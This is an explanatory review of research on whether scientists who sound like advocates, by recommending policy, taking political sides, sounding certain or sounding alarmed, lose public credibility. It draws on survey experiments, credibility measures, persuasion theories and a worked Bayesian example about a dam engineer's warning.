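# Does Sounding Like an Advocate Make Expert Warnings About Technology Less Credible?

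## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Scientists who study a danger are often the first people able to warn about it, and many also have views on what governments should do. Researchers who study science communication have long disputed whether voicing those views reduces public trust in them. In its everyday form, the claim is that people stop believing a scientist who campaigns because they suspect she picks her facts to suit her cause. The suspicion may also spread to her colleagues. Much of the research concerns climate scientists, but doctors who promote vaccines, physicists who warn about nuclear weapons and, more recently, researchers who warn about AI are also advised not to campaign.

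Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge, argued in 2024 that climate scientists should "refrain from engaging in activism" to protect the credibility of science (quoted in Malik et al., 2026). Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, reported that he was also concerned that activists who pretend to be scientists could "diminish academic credibility" across the field. Malik et al. dispute that activism threatens credibility. *Beyond advocacy* (Garrard et al., 2016) also disputed this, listing lost credibility first among the common objections to advocacy and finding little evidence for it inside academia. John Kotcher, who spent four years as a communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences and later ran one of the main experiments on the subject, nonetheless described "a lot of normative pressure" against anything resembling advocacy, in the Eos article *Scientist credibility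 unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. According to *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), both sides had argued "more by assumptions and anecdote than by evidence".

*Advocacy* (Messling, Lu and van Eck, 2025), an interview study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from her credibility with her peers, who alone can judge whether her work is sound. A scientist could lose one without losing the other. The experiments deal almost entirely with the public.

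### Four features, four outcomes

Messling and colleagues define advocacy as a plea in support of something, made to persuade others "to believe and act similarly". That covers a great deal. An invented case helps to pull it apart. A dam engineer writes to her local paper:

"Our inspection found corrosion in the spillway gates. We put the chance of a failure within ten years at 4 to 8 per cent. A failure would flood about 3,000 homes."

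This is measured framing: she states the danger with its uncertainty and without emotional emphasis. Four rewrites each change one feature.

| Feature | What changes in the letter |
|---|---|
| Policy advice | She adds: "The council should replace the gates this year." |
| Political side-taking | She adds: "I belong to the opposition party and will canvass for it in May." |
| Certainty | She gives the chance as "6 per cent", with no range. |
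| Alarm | She ends: "A failure would send a wall of black water through about 3,000 family homes." |

Any of the four might create an advocacy tone, the impression that she wants to win readers over to a course of action, whatever facts she states. The certainty rewrite is deliberately mild. Most people who wanted to sound sure would write "the gates will fail", which raises both her confidence and the size of the danger. A reader who then trusted her less might simply find the forecast implausible. Real warnings are even harder to interpret. "Ministers have ignored this for years, and unless they act now people will drown" has all four features, so if trust fell after it, nobody could tell which of them caused the drop.

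The supposed loss of credibility also needs to be defined. Readers of the letter might change their trust in the engineer, their trust in dam engineers generally, their belief that the gates are dangerous, or their support for replacing them. These can change separately. A resident who decides the engineer is a party hack may still buy flood insurance, and one who admires her may do nothing. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern similar to the second case in the Netherlands. Readers saw either a neutral or an advocating text on replacing garden tiles with plants. They rated the advocating scientist as slightly more credible, but his text made them no more likely to feel called to act.

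### Two maps of scientists' public roles

Before most of these experiments, scholars had classified the ways scientists can take part in politics, and experimenters have since used these classifications to write test messages. The better-known one comes from the American political scientist Roger Pielke. According to a review in American Scientist (2008), his 2007 book *The Honest Broker* combines two questions. The first, about science, is whether knowledge comes first and policy follows from it, or whether the people who will use the knowledge should help to shape it. The second, about democracy, is whether experts compete like any other interest group or clarify the options from which others choose.

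The crossing produces four roles, which Pielke illustrates with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. The pure scientist only describes a healthy diet. The science arbiter answers any factual questions the visitor asks, as a hotel concierge would. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. The honest broker of policy alternatives gives the visitor information on all the restaurants in town.

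People on both sides of the dispute cite Pielke as an opponent of advocacy. Malik et al. read him that way, which seems too strong. The closing chapter of *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2007) gives issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy", though Pielke complains that they crowd out the honest brokers. He condemns outright a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who hides a cause behind a show of neutrality. In a later essay under the same title, he calls this "the fastest route to pathologically politicizing science". RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists, carried a similar argument in defence of advocacy. The argument was that scientists have values, so critics will call uncomfortable work tainted whether or not the scientists keep quiet, and a scientist who states her values openly does not have to defend an impossible ideal. If that is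 right, concealment should, once an audience notices it, damage credibility more than candour does.

Pielke also expects the setting to matter. When a tornado approaches an auditorium, everyone inside wants to live, so an expert who says where and when it will strike has nearly settled what they should do. Facts alone would not settle whether the same people should permit abortion. The reviewer in American Scientist found this too simple, because new knowledge keeps moving questions from one kind to the other, as it has with burning carbon. Experts can also calm a conflict by narrowing the choice, as Britain's Warnock Commission did in 1984 with its 14-day limit on embryo research.

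Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, replaced the categories with a line that runs from factual statements to normative ones, about what people ought to do. Donner argues in *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy* that a scientist who moves towards the advocacy end relies more on her personal worldview, makes judgements with more scientific uncertainty, and runs a greater professional risk. "Humans are warming the climate" is near the factual end, while a call for a particular tax, based on a preference about who should pay, is near the normative end. Donner does not say where scientists should stand, only that they should think before choosing their own position.

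Kotcher based an experiment on a line of this kind. He wrote six Facebook posts for a fictional scientist. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists them in order: a recent finding, the risks of climate change, the pros and cons of different policies, a general call for action, an endorsement of limits on emissions from coal plants, and an endorsement of new nuclear plants.

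Pielke's categories and Donner's line both deal mainly with policy advice, and they fit the other features badly. Pielke groups campaigning for a candidate with campaigning for a policy, though an audience may react to them differently. Donner's line has no obvious place for an engineer who frightens people without recommending anything. And if uncertainty grows along the line, an experimenter who moves a message towards advocacy may also change its certainty.

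### How researchers measure credibility

Credibility here means how far an audience judges a speaker to be competent, honest and well-meaning. Studies usually measure it with a questionnaire that the communication researchers James McCroskey and Jason Teven published in 1999. Respondents rate a person on seven-point scales between opposites, such as "honest" and "dishonest". The full version has 18 pairs, six each for competence, trustworthiness (which later researchers often call integrity) and goodwill, a division that goes back to Aristotle. The standard instructions ask respondents to rate their manager.

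Kotcher cut the list to nine items, and other experimenters followed him. People rate how expert, intelligent and competent the scientist is; how honest, sincere and trustworthy; and how sensitive, concerned about society and caring. The researchers average the nine answers into one score. McCroskey, in *Source Credibility Measures*, tells users in capital letters not to add the three dimensions together, since that would mix "apples and oranges (and watermelons)". The warning also applies to averages, because an average is a sum divided by the number of items. If advocacy lowered a scientist's integrity rating by half a point and raised her goodwill rating by half a point, the average would stay the same.

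The separate scores for the nine items are more informative than their average, and are worth looking for in any study of this kind. In van Sebille's data, the advocating text raised four of the nine ratings, sensitivity most of all, and made no detectable difference to expertise, sincerity or trustworthiness. The defence of averaging is that the items were closely correlated, meaning that people who scored the scientist high on one tended to score him high on the rest. But a message can change some ratings and not others even when the ratings are correlated across people.

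*Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 181 articles from nearly seven decades and found no consensus on how to define or measure credibility. Beall and colleagues discovered after their experiment that their questionnaire had shown eight buttons with labels from one to seven, so a point on their scale is not quite equivalent to a point on other studies' scales.

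### What a survey experiment can show

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a message and compares their answers. If a pollster found that people who follow outspoken scientists distrust them, the distrust might have come first. Random assignment avoids this problem because the groups start out alike except for chance differences, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the message.

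A difference in credibility must come from whatever differed in the message, which is often more than one thing. Beall and colleagues assigned 2,453 American adults to twelve versions of a newspaper piece by a fictional Dr. Wilson, covering four topics, each with information only, an uncontroversial policy or a controversial one. For flu, the comparison between the two policy versions was clean, because they were identical except that one proposed signs about hand washing and the other compulsory yearly flu shots. The comparison between information and policy was less clean, because both policy versions also told readers that the flu "threatens everyone", that action was urgent and that the proposed remedy was cheap and effective, which added some alarm and some reassurance to the advice. Van Sebille and colleagues changed even more. Their advocate spoke in the first person, admitted uncertainty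 and mentioned that he had taken the tiles out of his own garden.

The analysis covered 996 people in four groups, since the researchers also varied the illustration. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of seven in every group. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if the probability (p) of a gap at least that large would be less than 5 per cent if the messages truly had the same effect. The researchers compared the groups pair by pair, correcting for the higher risk of a chance finding when making several comparisons, and found no significant difference. When they ignored the illustrations and pooled the readers into two groups, the advocate scored significantly higher (p = 0.005).

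Statistical significance does not measure how large a difference is. Researchers measure that with an effect size, commonly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Calculated from the published figures, the Dutch gap is about 0.16 of a point, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. That is small but typical. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message and found a median difference in persuasiveness of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Which version was more persuasive often changed from one message to the next. These studies measured persuasion, not trust in the speaker, but they are a reason to be wary of any conclusion about tone based on a single text.

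Van Sebille's scores also show a ceiling effect. When most people already give high marks, a message has little room to raise them, so a real gain can go undetected. But a scientist who starts at 5.1 out of seven has plenty of room to fall, so a ceiling cannot explain why an experiment failed to find a loss. The topic might explain it, because few people have strong feelings about patio tiles.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a small effect. With about 200 readers per version, roughly what Beall and colleagues had, an experiment would miss a true effect of a fifth of a standard deviation about half the time. On their climate topic, the scientist who backed a controversial policy and the one who gave only information scored 0.01 of a point apart. Given the spread of the ratings, though, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about a quarter of a point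 to a gain of the same size.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The remedy is to decide beforehand what size of difference would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. In Halsey's invented example, a biologist compares the heart rates of deer while walking and while rutting, and regards any gap under 10 beats a minute as trivial. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but this does not by itself show that the difference is trivial. If the data exclude gaps of more than 10 beats in both directions, the biologist may conclude that there is no meaningful difference. If they exclude such gaps in only one direction, the biologist needs data from more deer. The equivalent for advocacy would be to decide,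 before collecting any answers, the smallest drop in credibility that ought to worry a scientist.

Even a large and well-run experiment usually measures responses to one reading of one message. Hanimann and colleagues distinguish credibility, a judgement of the moment, from trust, an attitude that rests on past experience. Readers have no past experience of a fictional professor, so their responses to one measure credibility rather than trust. Van Sebille and colleagues did not follow their readers over time, and they expect that the effect of a single text would be very small weeks or years later. They also suggest that steady advocacy by many climate scientists might raise credibility in the long run. That is possible, but their data cannot rule out the opposite. Outside the laboratory, the same expert may issue the same warning for twenty years while opponents attack her funding, her politics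 and her old predictions, which the Dutch survey did not simulate.

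## Why tone might lower or raise credibility: the theories

The everyday explanation for a loss of credibility is that listeners know a campaigner has a reason to exaggerate. Psychologists have found at least two different suspicions in that explanation, which damage credibility in different ways. Tone can also lower trust when nobody suspects the speaker's motives, and it can sometimes raise trust.

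### Suspicion about motives

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment about a small American town whose main employer was endangering the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of major changes to the company's waste disposal. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism.

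*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) explains how a listener considers why a speaker takes his position. The reason may be the facts, his own leanings, or pressure from his audience. If his leanings or audience would have led him to the same position anyway, the facts are only one possible cause, and the listener gives them less weight. If he takes the position despite those influences, the facts are the best remaining explanation.

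A listener may suspect a speaker of knowledge bias, which means sincerely believing a skewed version of the facts, or of reporting bias, which means knowing the facts but being unwilling to state them fully. Participants judged the environmentalists' lawyer sincere but doubted that he was right. They thought the lawyer who told an environmentalist audience what it wanted to hear was insincere. Both lawyers were less persuasive than one whose background or audience would have led people to expect the opposite position.

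Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, showed that people can think a speaker is biased without thinking he is dishonest, and that perceived bias lowers persuasion and credibility beyond any effect of perceived dishonesty, ignorance or unpleasantness. The nine-item questionnaire that Kotcher and others used in their advocacy experiment has no item for bias, so a scientist whom readers thought honest but one-sided could score well on it.

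Taking a political side gives grounds for both suspicions. If the dam engineer is canvassing for the opposition, she may be too quick to see government neglect, and her party may gain from a scare. Policy advice alone gives weaker grounds, because an engineer with no cause might well recommend new gates.

Wood's own experiment is a reason not to exaggerate the damage. She had 288 women read a fellow student's views on free speech and then his opinion on whether the campus should restrict pornography, which always opposed their own. He seemed more biased and was less persuasive when his opinion followed from his views on free speech than when it came as a surprise. But in both cases he was about as persuasive, with no detectable difference, as a student whose views on free speech the readers did not know. Most experiments on advocacy compare a scientist who campaigns with one who only informs,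 which is closer to the comparison with the unknown student.

The same reasoning implies that speakers gain credibility by arguing against their apparent interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) found a limit to this gain in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, in which 66 students read the opening of a letter about who should receive a scholarship. When the writer recommended a rival instead of himself, readers rated his trustworthiness at 1.86 on a scale from -3 to +3, compared with 0.83 when he recommended himself. When he recommended a group to which he did not belong, he scored 0.87, compared with 1.36 when he recommended his own, a difference that chance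 could easily explain.

Their explanation is that giving up a personal advantage looks selfless, while giving up a group's advantage also looks disloyal. In a second experiment, people read the writer who went against his group more closely, so the quality of his arguments mattered more. An engineer who risks her job by contradicting her employer should therefore gain trust, while one who only breaks with her profession may just get more attention, which helps her if her case is good.

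Listeners may also judge a speaker by the role they expect. Someone who asks a scientist for facts, as Pielke's visitor asks the concierge, and gets a campaign speech has reason to wonder about the scientist's motives. But an audience that expects a campaigner may find a dry list of findings evasive. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012) found in *Communicating climate science* that people who expected persuasion responded better to a persuasive message. If credibility depends on expectations in this way, advocacy could harm it less as audiences get used to scientists who campaign, and the harm could differ between countries that expect different things of scientists.

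### Resistance to the message

Listeners may resent a speaker even if they trust her motives. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is taking away a choice become motivated to get it back, a state he called reactance. They may reject the advice, do the opposite or disparage the person who gave it. Reactance occurs only when a message seems to threaten a freedom the listener values.

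Reactance should depend heavily on whom the advice would constrain. "You must leave your homes" limits the reader, so it should arouse more reactance than "The council should replace the gates this year," which limits only the councillors. Of the two flu policies that Beall and colleagues tested, compulsory yearly shots should arouse far more reactance than signs about hand washing. The resistance should weaken if the speaker explicitly leaves the decision to the listener, and listeners who already wanted to do what the speaker recommends have nothing to resist.

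Identity-protective reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence in ways that protect one's place in a group. Some beliefs come to signal membership in a political or cultural camp. A person gains almost nothing by holding the correct view about a national danger, because her opinion alone will not change policy, but she may lose friends and standing by holding a view associated with the other side. She therefore has a motive to find fault with evidence that threatens her camp's position, and the easiest target is the person who presents it. If an engineer mentions her party while warning about a dam, she links the warning to that party and gives readers on the other side a motive to doubt her.

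The same mechanism should raise her credibility among readers who share her party. An experiment that reported only the average could then miss two large, opposite effects of side-taking. The effect should also reverse when a speaker from the audience's own side delivers unwelcome news, though the audience may then suspect the speaker of disloyalty, as Petty and colleagues described.

### Sounding sure and sounding frightening

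Most of these theories treat tone as a clue to something the speaker might be hiding, but it can also be a clue to how much she knows. According to the confidence heuristic, people who know more generally sound more confident, so a listener who cannot examine the evidence does well to defer to whoever sounds surer. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, credit the theory to Thomas and McFadyen. They tested it with pairs of people who had to pick the same suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a good police likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's. Partners with better evidence tended to be more confident and to win the argument. The effect was about as strong over instant messaging as face to face, so it seems to come mostly from words.

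This works because both partners win or lose together. Pulford and colleagues contrast it with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. He may know more than the customer, but his interests differ from hers, so his confidence should not impress her. The effect of certainty therefore depends on the other features of a message. A confident engineer with no visible cause to promote should sound like a partner with a good likeness, while one on a party platform may sound more like the dealer.

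People can be misled when they take confidence as a sign of expertise. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) found that college students tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to a reasonably accurate one. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confidence backfires once listeners can see that a confident adviser was wrong, but also that people were less interested in paying to see an adviser's record when he sounded sure. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation itself is highly certain. Readers can check little of a ten-year forecast about a dam for a long time, so an expert may not lose credibility for sounding certain until the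 forecast fails.

The most detailed theory about alarm is the extended parallel process model. The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages work in some studies and backfire in others. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that listeners make. They first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them, and if it seems trivial or remote, they do nothing further. In the 1980s, for example, American officials announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer. Testing was cheap and simple, but the public response was minimal because few people felt at risk.

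If the threat seems serious, the listener judges efficacy, meaning whether something would work against it and whether she could do it. While efficacy seems greater than the threat, she tries to control the danger, and a more frightening message makes her try harder. Once the threat seems greater, she tries to control her fear instead by avoiding the subject, playing it down, or deciding that the speaker is manipulating her. Witte calls this crossover the critical point. People who see no remedy reach it immediately.

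Alarm can therefore damage trust in the speaker, because one way people cope with fear is to accuse the speaker of manipulation. It also follows that policy advice can protect a speaker who sounds alarmed, since advice is often the only part of a warning that offers a remedy. This contradicts the everyday claim that advice and alarm both reduce trust. An alarmed scientist who declines on principle to recommend anything would be in the worst position. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, in which 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risks of an accident and 40 per cent wanted to know what measures would protect them if one happened.

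The theory is harder to apply to a dam because Witte's standard remedies are things one person can buy and use, such as sunscreen. Residents cannot replace spillway gates, and the advice to the council may leave them feeling as helpless as before unless they think the council will listen. The model is also hard to disprove, because a researcher can explain any failed message by supposing that efficacy was too low. Witte acknowledged in 1995 that nobody had yet explored the critical point, so a speaker could not use the theory to predict how much alarm would be too much.

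### A worked example

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, offers a way to work out how much a listener should discount a warning. It updates the probability of a claim according to how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks that one in ten of the dangers people talk about is real. Of 1,000 supposed dangers, 100 are real and 900 are not. A neutral expert warns about 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the others, which makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. So when she warns about a danger, the listener can put the chance that it is real at 90 out of 180, or 50 per cent.

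An advocate warns about 95 of the 100 real dangers and 540 of the 900 others, so the chance that one of her warnings is correct is 95 out of 635, or about 15 per cent. A third speaker loses money or status whenever she warns, perhaps because she works for the company that would have to pay. She warns about only 50 of the real dangers and 18 of the others, so the chance that one of her warnings is correct is about 74 per cent.

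| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief if she looks into it and gives no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 50% | about 1% |
| Advocate | 95% | 60% | about 15% | about 1% |
| Warns against her own interest | 50% | 2% | about 74% | about 5% |

The advocate misses fewer real dangers than anyone else, and nothing in the example implies that she is lying. She may have a knowledge bias. She may also think a missed disaster is so much worse than a false alarm that slight evidence justifies a warning, which is a respectable view about dams. A listener could fully trust her honesty, competence and goodwill and still reasonably raise their estimate of the danger only from 10 to 15 per cent.

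The advocate's warnings are less informative only because of her false alarms. If she warned about 20 per cent of the unreal dangers instead of 60, her warning would raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real to about 35 per cent. When she examines a danger and decides not to warn, her decision is almost as informative as the neutral expert's, because she warns so readily. An advocate known to have dismissed some scares should therefore be more persuasive about the rest.

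### Do audiences reason like this?

The example assumes that the listener knows how often each speaker warns, but almost nobody knows this about a scientist quoted in a newspaper. The listener has to guess what kind of speaker she is hearing, and the warning itself affects the guess.

Suppose she thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the neutral expert or the advocate. After the warning, she should think the danger about 23 per cent likely. From the warning alone, she should also think it 78 per cent likely that the speaker is the advocate, because advocates warn much more often than neutral experts about dangers she considers improbable. A second listener who already thought the danger 90 per cent likely would raise her estimate that the speaker is an advocate only from 50 to 53 per cent. So doubters can come to see a scientist as an activist after hearing a neutral sentence, and believers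 who heard the same sentence can fail to see why. Different starting beliefs are enough to produce this split, though researchers who observe it might attribute it to identity-protective reasoning.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) call the relationship between source and message "bi-directional", and there is good evidence that people judge each by the other. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked Americans how strongly they would believe in human-caused climate change if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 per cent of climate scientists agreed on it. They also asked how skilled and how biased the scientists would be, defining bias as a tendency to state a position whatever the evidence, which comes close to the advocate in the table. Among the 847 people who received no further information, higher agreement raised average belief, and it raised ratings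 of the agreeing scientists' skill and bias. Some people seem to find near-unanimity suspicious. When agreement rose from 97 to 99 per cent, 54 per cent of people lowered their belief, though some of that may be noise in their answers.

A warning can make a distrustful listener less worried. *Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) found that a small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists moved away from the scientific consensus when told about it. That fits Bayes' rule if they think scientists are more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. If a listener puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent, and thinks the speaker warns about 60 per cent of real dangers and 90 per cent of unreal ones, a warning would lower that chance to about 7 per cent.

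The example also leaves out how the warning sounds. Some listeners may see an engineer who pleads with the council as a campaigner, but others will think that people do not normally plead about spillway gates unless they have seen a problem. If a listener believed that engineers plead in 60 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 5 per cent where it is not, the plea would raise her belief in the danger from 10 to about 57 per cent, more than the neutral expert's warning would. Whether strong feeling raises or lowers belief depends on how often the listener thinks people show it when there is no danger, so experts who are always alarmed lose this advantage.

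Wood's experiment comes closest to a direct test. In one version the student said he "definitely" thought the campus should or should not allow pornography, and in the other he said "I guess it possibly should" or should not. Readers of the stronger version thought he was more committed to his position in private. They rated him less objective but not detectably less sincere, which is the honest-but-biased judgement again. Their own opinions moved about as much as those of readers of the weaker version. But the speaker was a student discussing a campus issue that his readers did not consider especially important, and neither version expressed fear or grief.

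Finally, real warnings come with reasons, while the example reduces them to a yes or a no. People who doubt a speaker's motives may read her arguments more carefully. Petty and colleagues report that readers who were not inclined to think hard scrutinised a message more when the speaker argued for his own interest than when he argued against it. An advocate with strong evidence can therefore regain some of the credibility she loses through her reputation, at least with readers who reach the evidence.

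A warning from an expert who sounds like an advocate may also become more persuasive over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951) investigated a "sleeper effect", in which a message from a suspect source gains influence over the following weeks. This may happen because people remember the message but forget to discount it for the speaker's motives. If the effect applies to warnings, a survey taken minutes after reading would overstate how much advocacy reduces belief in the danger in the long run. The effect would have less bearing on the speaker's reputation, since people who forget who warned them cannot credit her with the warning.

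## Experiments on scientists who recommend a policy

Most of these theories imply that a scientist can recommend a policy without losing much credibility. They predict that readers will turn against her mainly when the policy would restrict their own choices, or when they suspect that she is using the danger to promote something she already wanted. The experimental results fit these predictions fairly well, although few of the experiments varied only the advice.

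### Six Facebook posts

In an experiment run in the summer of 2014 and published in 2017, Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of the fictional Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each person then read one of six posts, which ranged from a new finding to an endorsement of nuclear power. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, says the finding was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. Skeptical Science's *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* quotes two of the other posts, a general call for a "strong effort" against climate change and a request for "strict limits on carbon emissions from coal power plants". Respondents rated Wilson's credibility and motives, and said how much they trusted climate scientists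 or weathercasters in general.

The scientist's credibility fell only when he backed new nuclear plants. The researchers suggested that readers may have thought he was using climate change to justify expanding nuclear power. They also pointed out that just over half of Americans polled in 2014 opposed new plants. If people trust a scientist less whenever they disagree with him, any unpopular policy should lower his credibility, whereas if they suspect a pretext, only policies that seem a strange response to the danger should. The result for one unpopular policy can't show which explanation is right.

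The nuclear result also fits poorly with the theory that speakers gain credibility by taking an unexpected position. Readers who expected a climate scientist to prefer wind and solar power might have concluded that he supported nuclear power because of the facts. If any did, they were too few to prevent his loss of credibility.

One of the researchers described some limits of the experiment in The Conversation. Respondents saw a post in which Wilson promoted an interview, but not the interview itself. They rated all six posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment did not test openly partisan statements. Wilson was also an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more freedom than a woman or a non-white scientist would have. Conservatives found him less credible whether he advocated something or only stated facts.

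About 200 people read each post, which is too few to reliably detect small losses of credibility. Kotcher's conclusion that scientists have "considerable latitude" therefore rests on the absence of large losses.

### Unpopular policies and personal ones

Beall and colleagues, including Kotcher, tested whether controversy explained the nuclear result. In October and November 2015 they varied the topic and the policy that Dr. Wilson recommended, this time in a newspaper opinion piece. The table shows how much his credibility changed, on their eight-point scale, compared with a piece that contained only information. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The last column shows how controversial readers rated the more contentious policy, from one to five.

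| Topic | Uncontroversial policy | Change | Controversial policy | Change | Controversy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | -0.38* | 3.64 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | -0.05 | Limits on medicinal use | +0.17 | 3.25 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal development | +0.26* | 3.20 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29* | A mandatory measure | +0.01 | 3.51 |

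Controversy doesn't explain the pattern well. Readers found the mandatory climate measure nearly as controversial as compulsory flu shots, but Wilson lost credibility only when he recommended the flu shots. Limits on coastal development were also contentious, and he gained credibility by backing them. The researchers suggest that what matters is whom the policy affects. A vaccine mandate applies to everyone, while limits on coastal development don't restrict most people because they own no land on the coast. Reactance theory would predict this result, but the researchers thought of the explanation after seeing the data. A direct test would have a scientist recommend the same policy to people it would apply to and people it would not.

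The loss of credibility over flu shots was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average rating across the experiment was 5.77 out of eight, so even the version of Wilson who wanted compulsory vaccination probably remained fairly credible to most readers. The gains were about a fifth of a standard deviation, and may be partly due to efficacy, since the advice came with reassurance.

The researchers also asked why people thought Wilson had written the piece. On all four topics, readers of either policy version were more likely than readers of the information-only version to think he wanted to persuade the public to act. People who thought so rated him slightly more credible on flu and climate change, and no differently on the other two topics. His credibility was far more closely related to how much people thought he wanted to serve the public. The call for compulsory flu shots lowered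 ratings of his wish to serve the public by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and of his wish to inform people by 0.68.

The researchers assigned the articles at random but could not assign opinions about Wilson's motives, so a reader who liked him for some other reason might have rated both his motives and his credibility highly. Even so, the results count against the simplest version of the claim, that people distrust a scientist as soon as they realise he wants to persuade them.

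The flu result is not enough to show that scientists should avoid advising people to change, but another experiment points the same way. According to *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (Pfänder and colleagues, 2026), Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020) found that people tended to trust climate scientists less after reading that individual behaviour or public policy needed to change. Trust fell in the field as a whole, which had not happened with Kotcher's posts. Reactance easily explains the loss when the message asked readers to change their own habits, but less easily when it asked for a change in public policy, unless readers expected to pay for the policy.

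### Scientists who declare their values

Some defenders of advocacy advise scientists to state their values openly, so that audiences can allow for them. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested the effect of such disclosure using the example of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastic bottles and food can linings. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration declared BPA safe, while another federal programme expressed concern about its health effects.

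The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read the last slide of a talk by the fictional Dr. Riley Spence. In the first experiment, with 494 people, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. In the second, with 482 different people, he recommended either stronger or weaker regulation. The slide also said that he put economic growth first, said that he put public health first, or mentioned no values.

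Participants rated Spence's competence and honesty. They also rated how much they trusted him to, for example, report all sides fairly and keep his conclusions independent of his politics. These trust questions cover bias, which the nine-item credibility questionnaire leaves out. Both scales ran from one to seven.

Declaring his values did not detectably raise trust in Spence in either experiment, even among people who shared those values. In the first, trust fell by 0.89 points when he put economic growth first and by 0.46 when he put public health first. In the second, it fell by 1.05 points when he put growth first and by 0.27 when he put health first, though the 0.27 drop could be due to chance.

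Among people who themselves put public health first, trust fell by 0.92 of a point when Spence declared the same priority and concluded that BPA was harmful. When he declared it and concluded that BPA was harmless, trust fell by only 0.19, too small a change to distinguish from chance. This looks like the discounting that Wood studied, and it happened even though these readers approved of his values.

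That loss almost disappeared when Spence was giving policy advice. Among the same kind of reader, declaring a concern for health before recommending stronger regulation lowered trust by only 0.06. People may think that values belong in a recommendation but not in a reading of the evidence. If so, a dam engineer should say "I care about these families" when she requests new gates, not when she describes the corrosion. But the evidence for this is thin. Elliott and colleagues ran the two experiments on separate days and did not randomly assign people between them. Each group compared had only about 140 to 170 people, and the researchers call their results exploratory.

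Spence's recommendation affected trust more than whether he declared his values. On average, people trusted him 1.46 points more when he wanted stronger rather than weaker regulation. In the first experiment, they trusted him 1.33 points more when he found harm than when he found none. These differences are several times larger than most effects in this literature. They suggest that people may trust a scientist less for offering reassurance about a suspect chemical than for warning about it. The participants were younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and about two-thirds preferred protecting health to promoting growth, so another audience might respond differently.

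The second experiment cannot show how much credibility a scientist loses by recommending a policy, because Spence always recommended one. Neither experiment tests the argument that hiding one's values is worse than disclosing them, because nobody exposed the values that the silent version of Spence kept to himself. A fair test would include a version in which readers later learn what he had hidden.

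### Expectations and personal conduct

Beall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012) led some people to believe that most climate scientists want to inform the public and others to believe that most want to persuade it. The researchers also varied the style of the message people read. Trust rose when the style matched the belief and fell when it did not.

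This makes it harder to generalize about advocacy, since the same sentence could help a scientist's credibility in one setting and hurt it in another. It may also explain some of the mild results above. Beall's Dr. Wilson wrote an opinion piece, where readers expect opinions. A scientist who made the same recommendation in an official hazard report might lose more credibility, but none of these experiments tested that.

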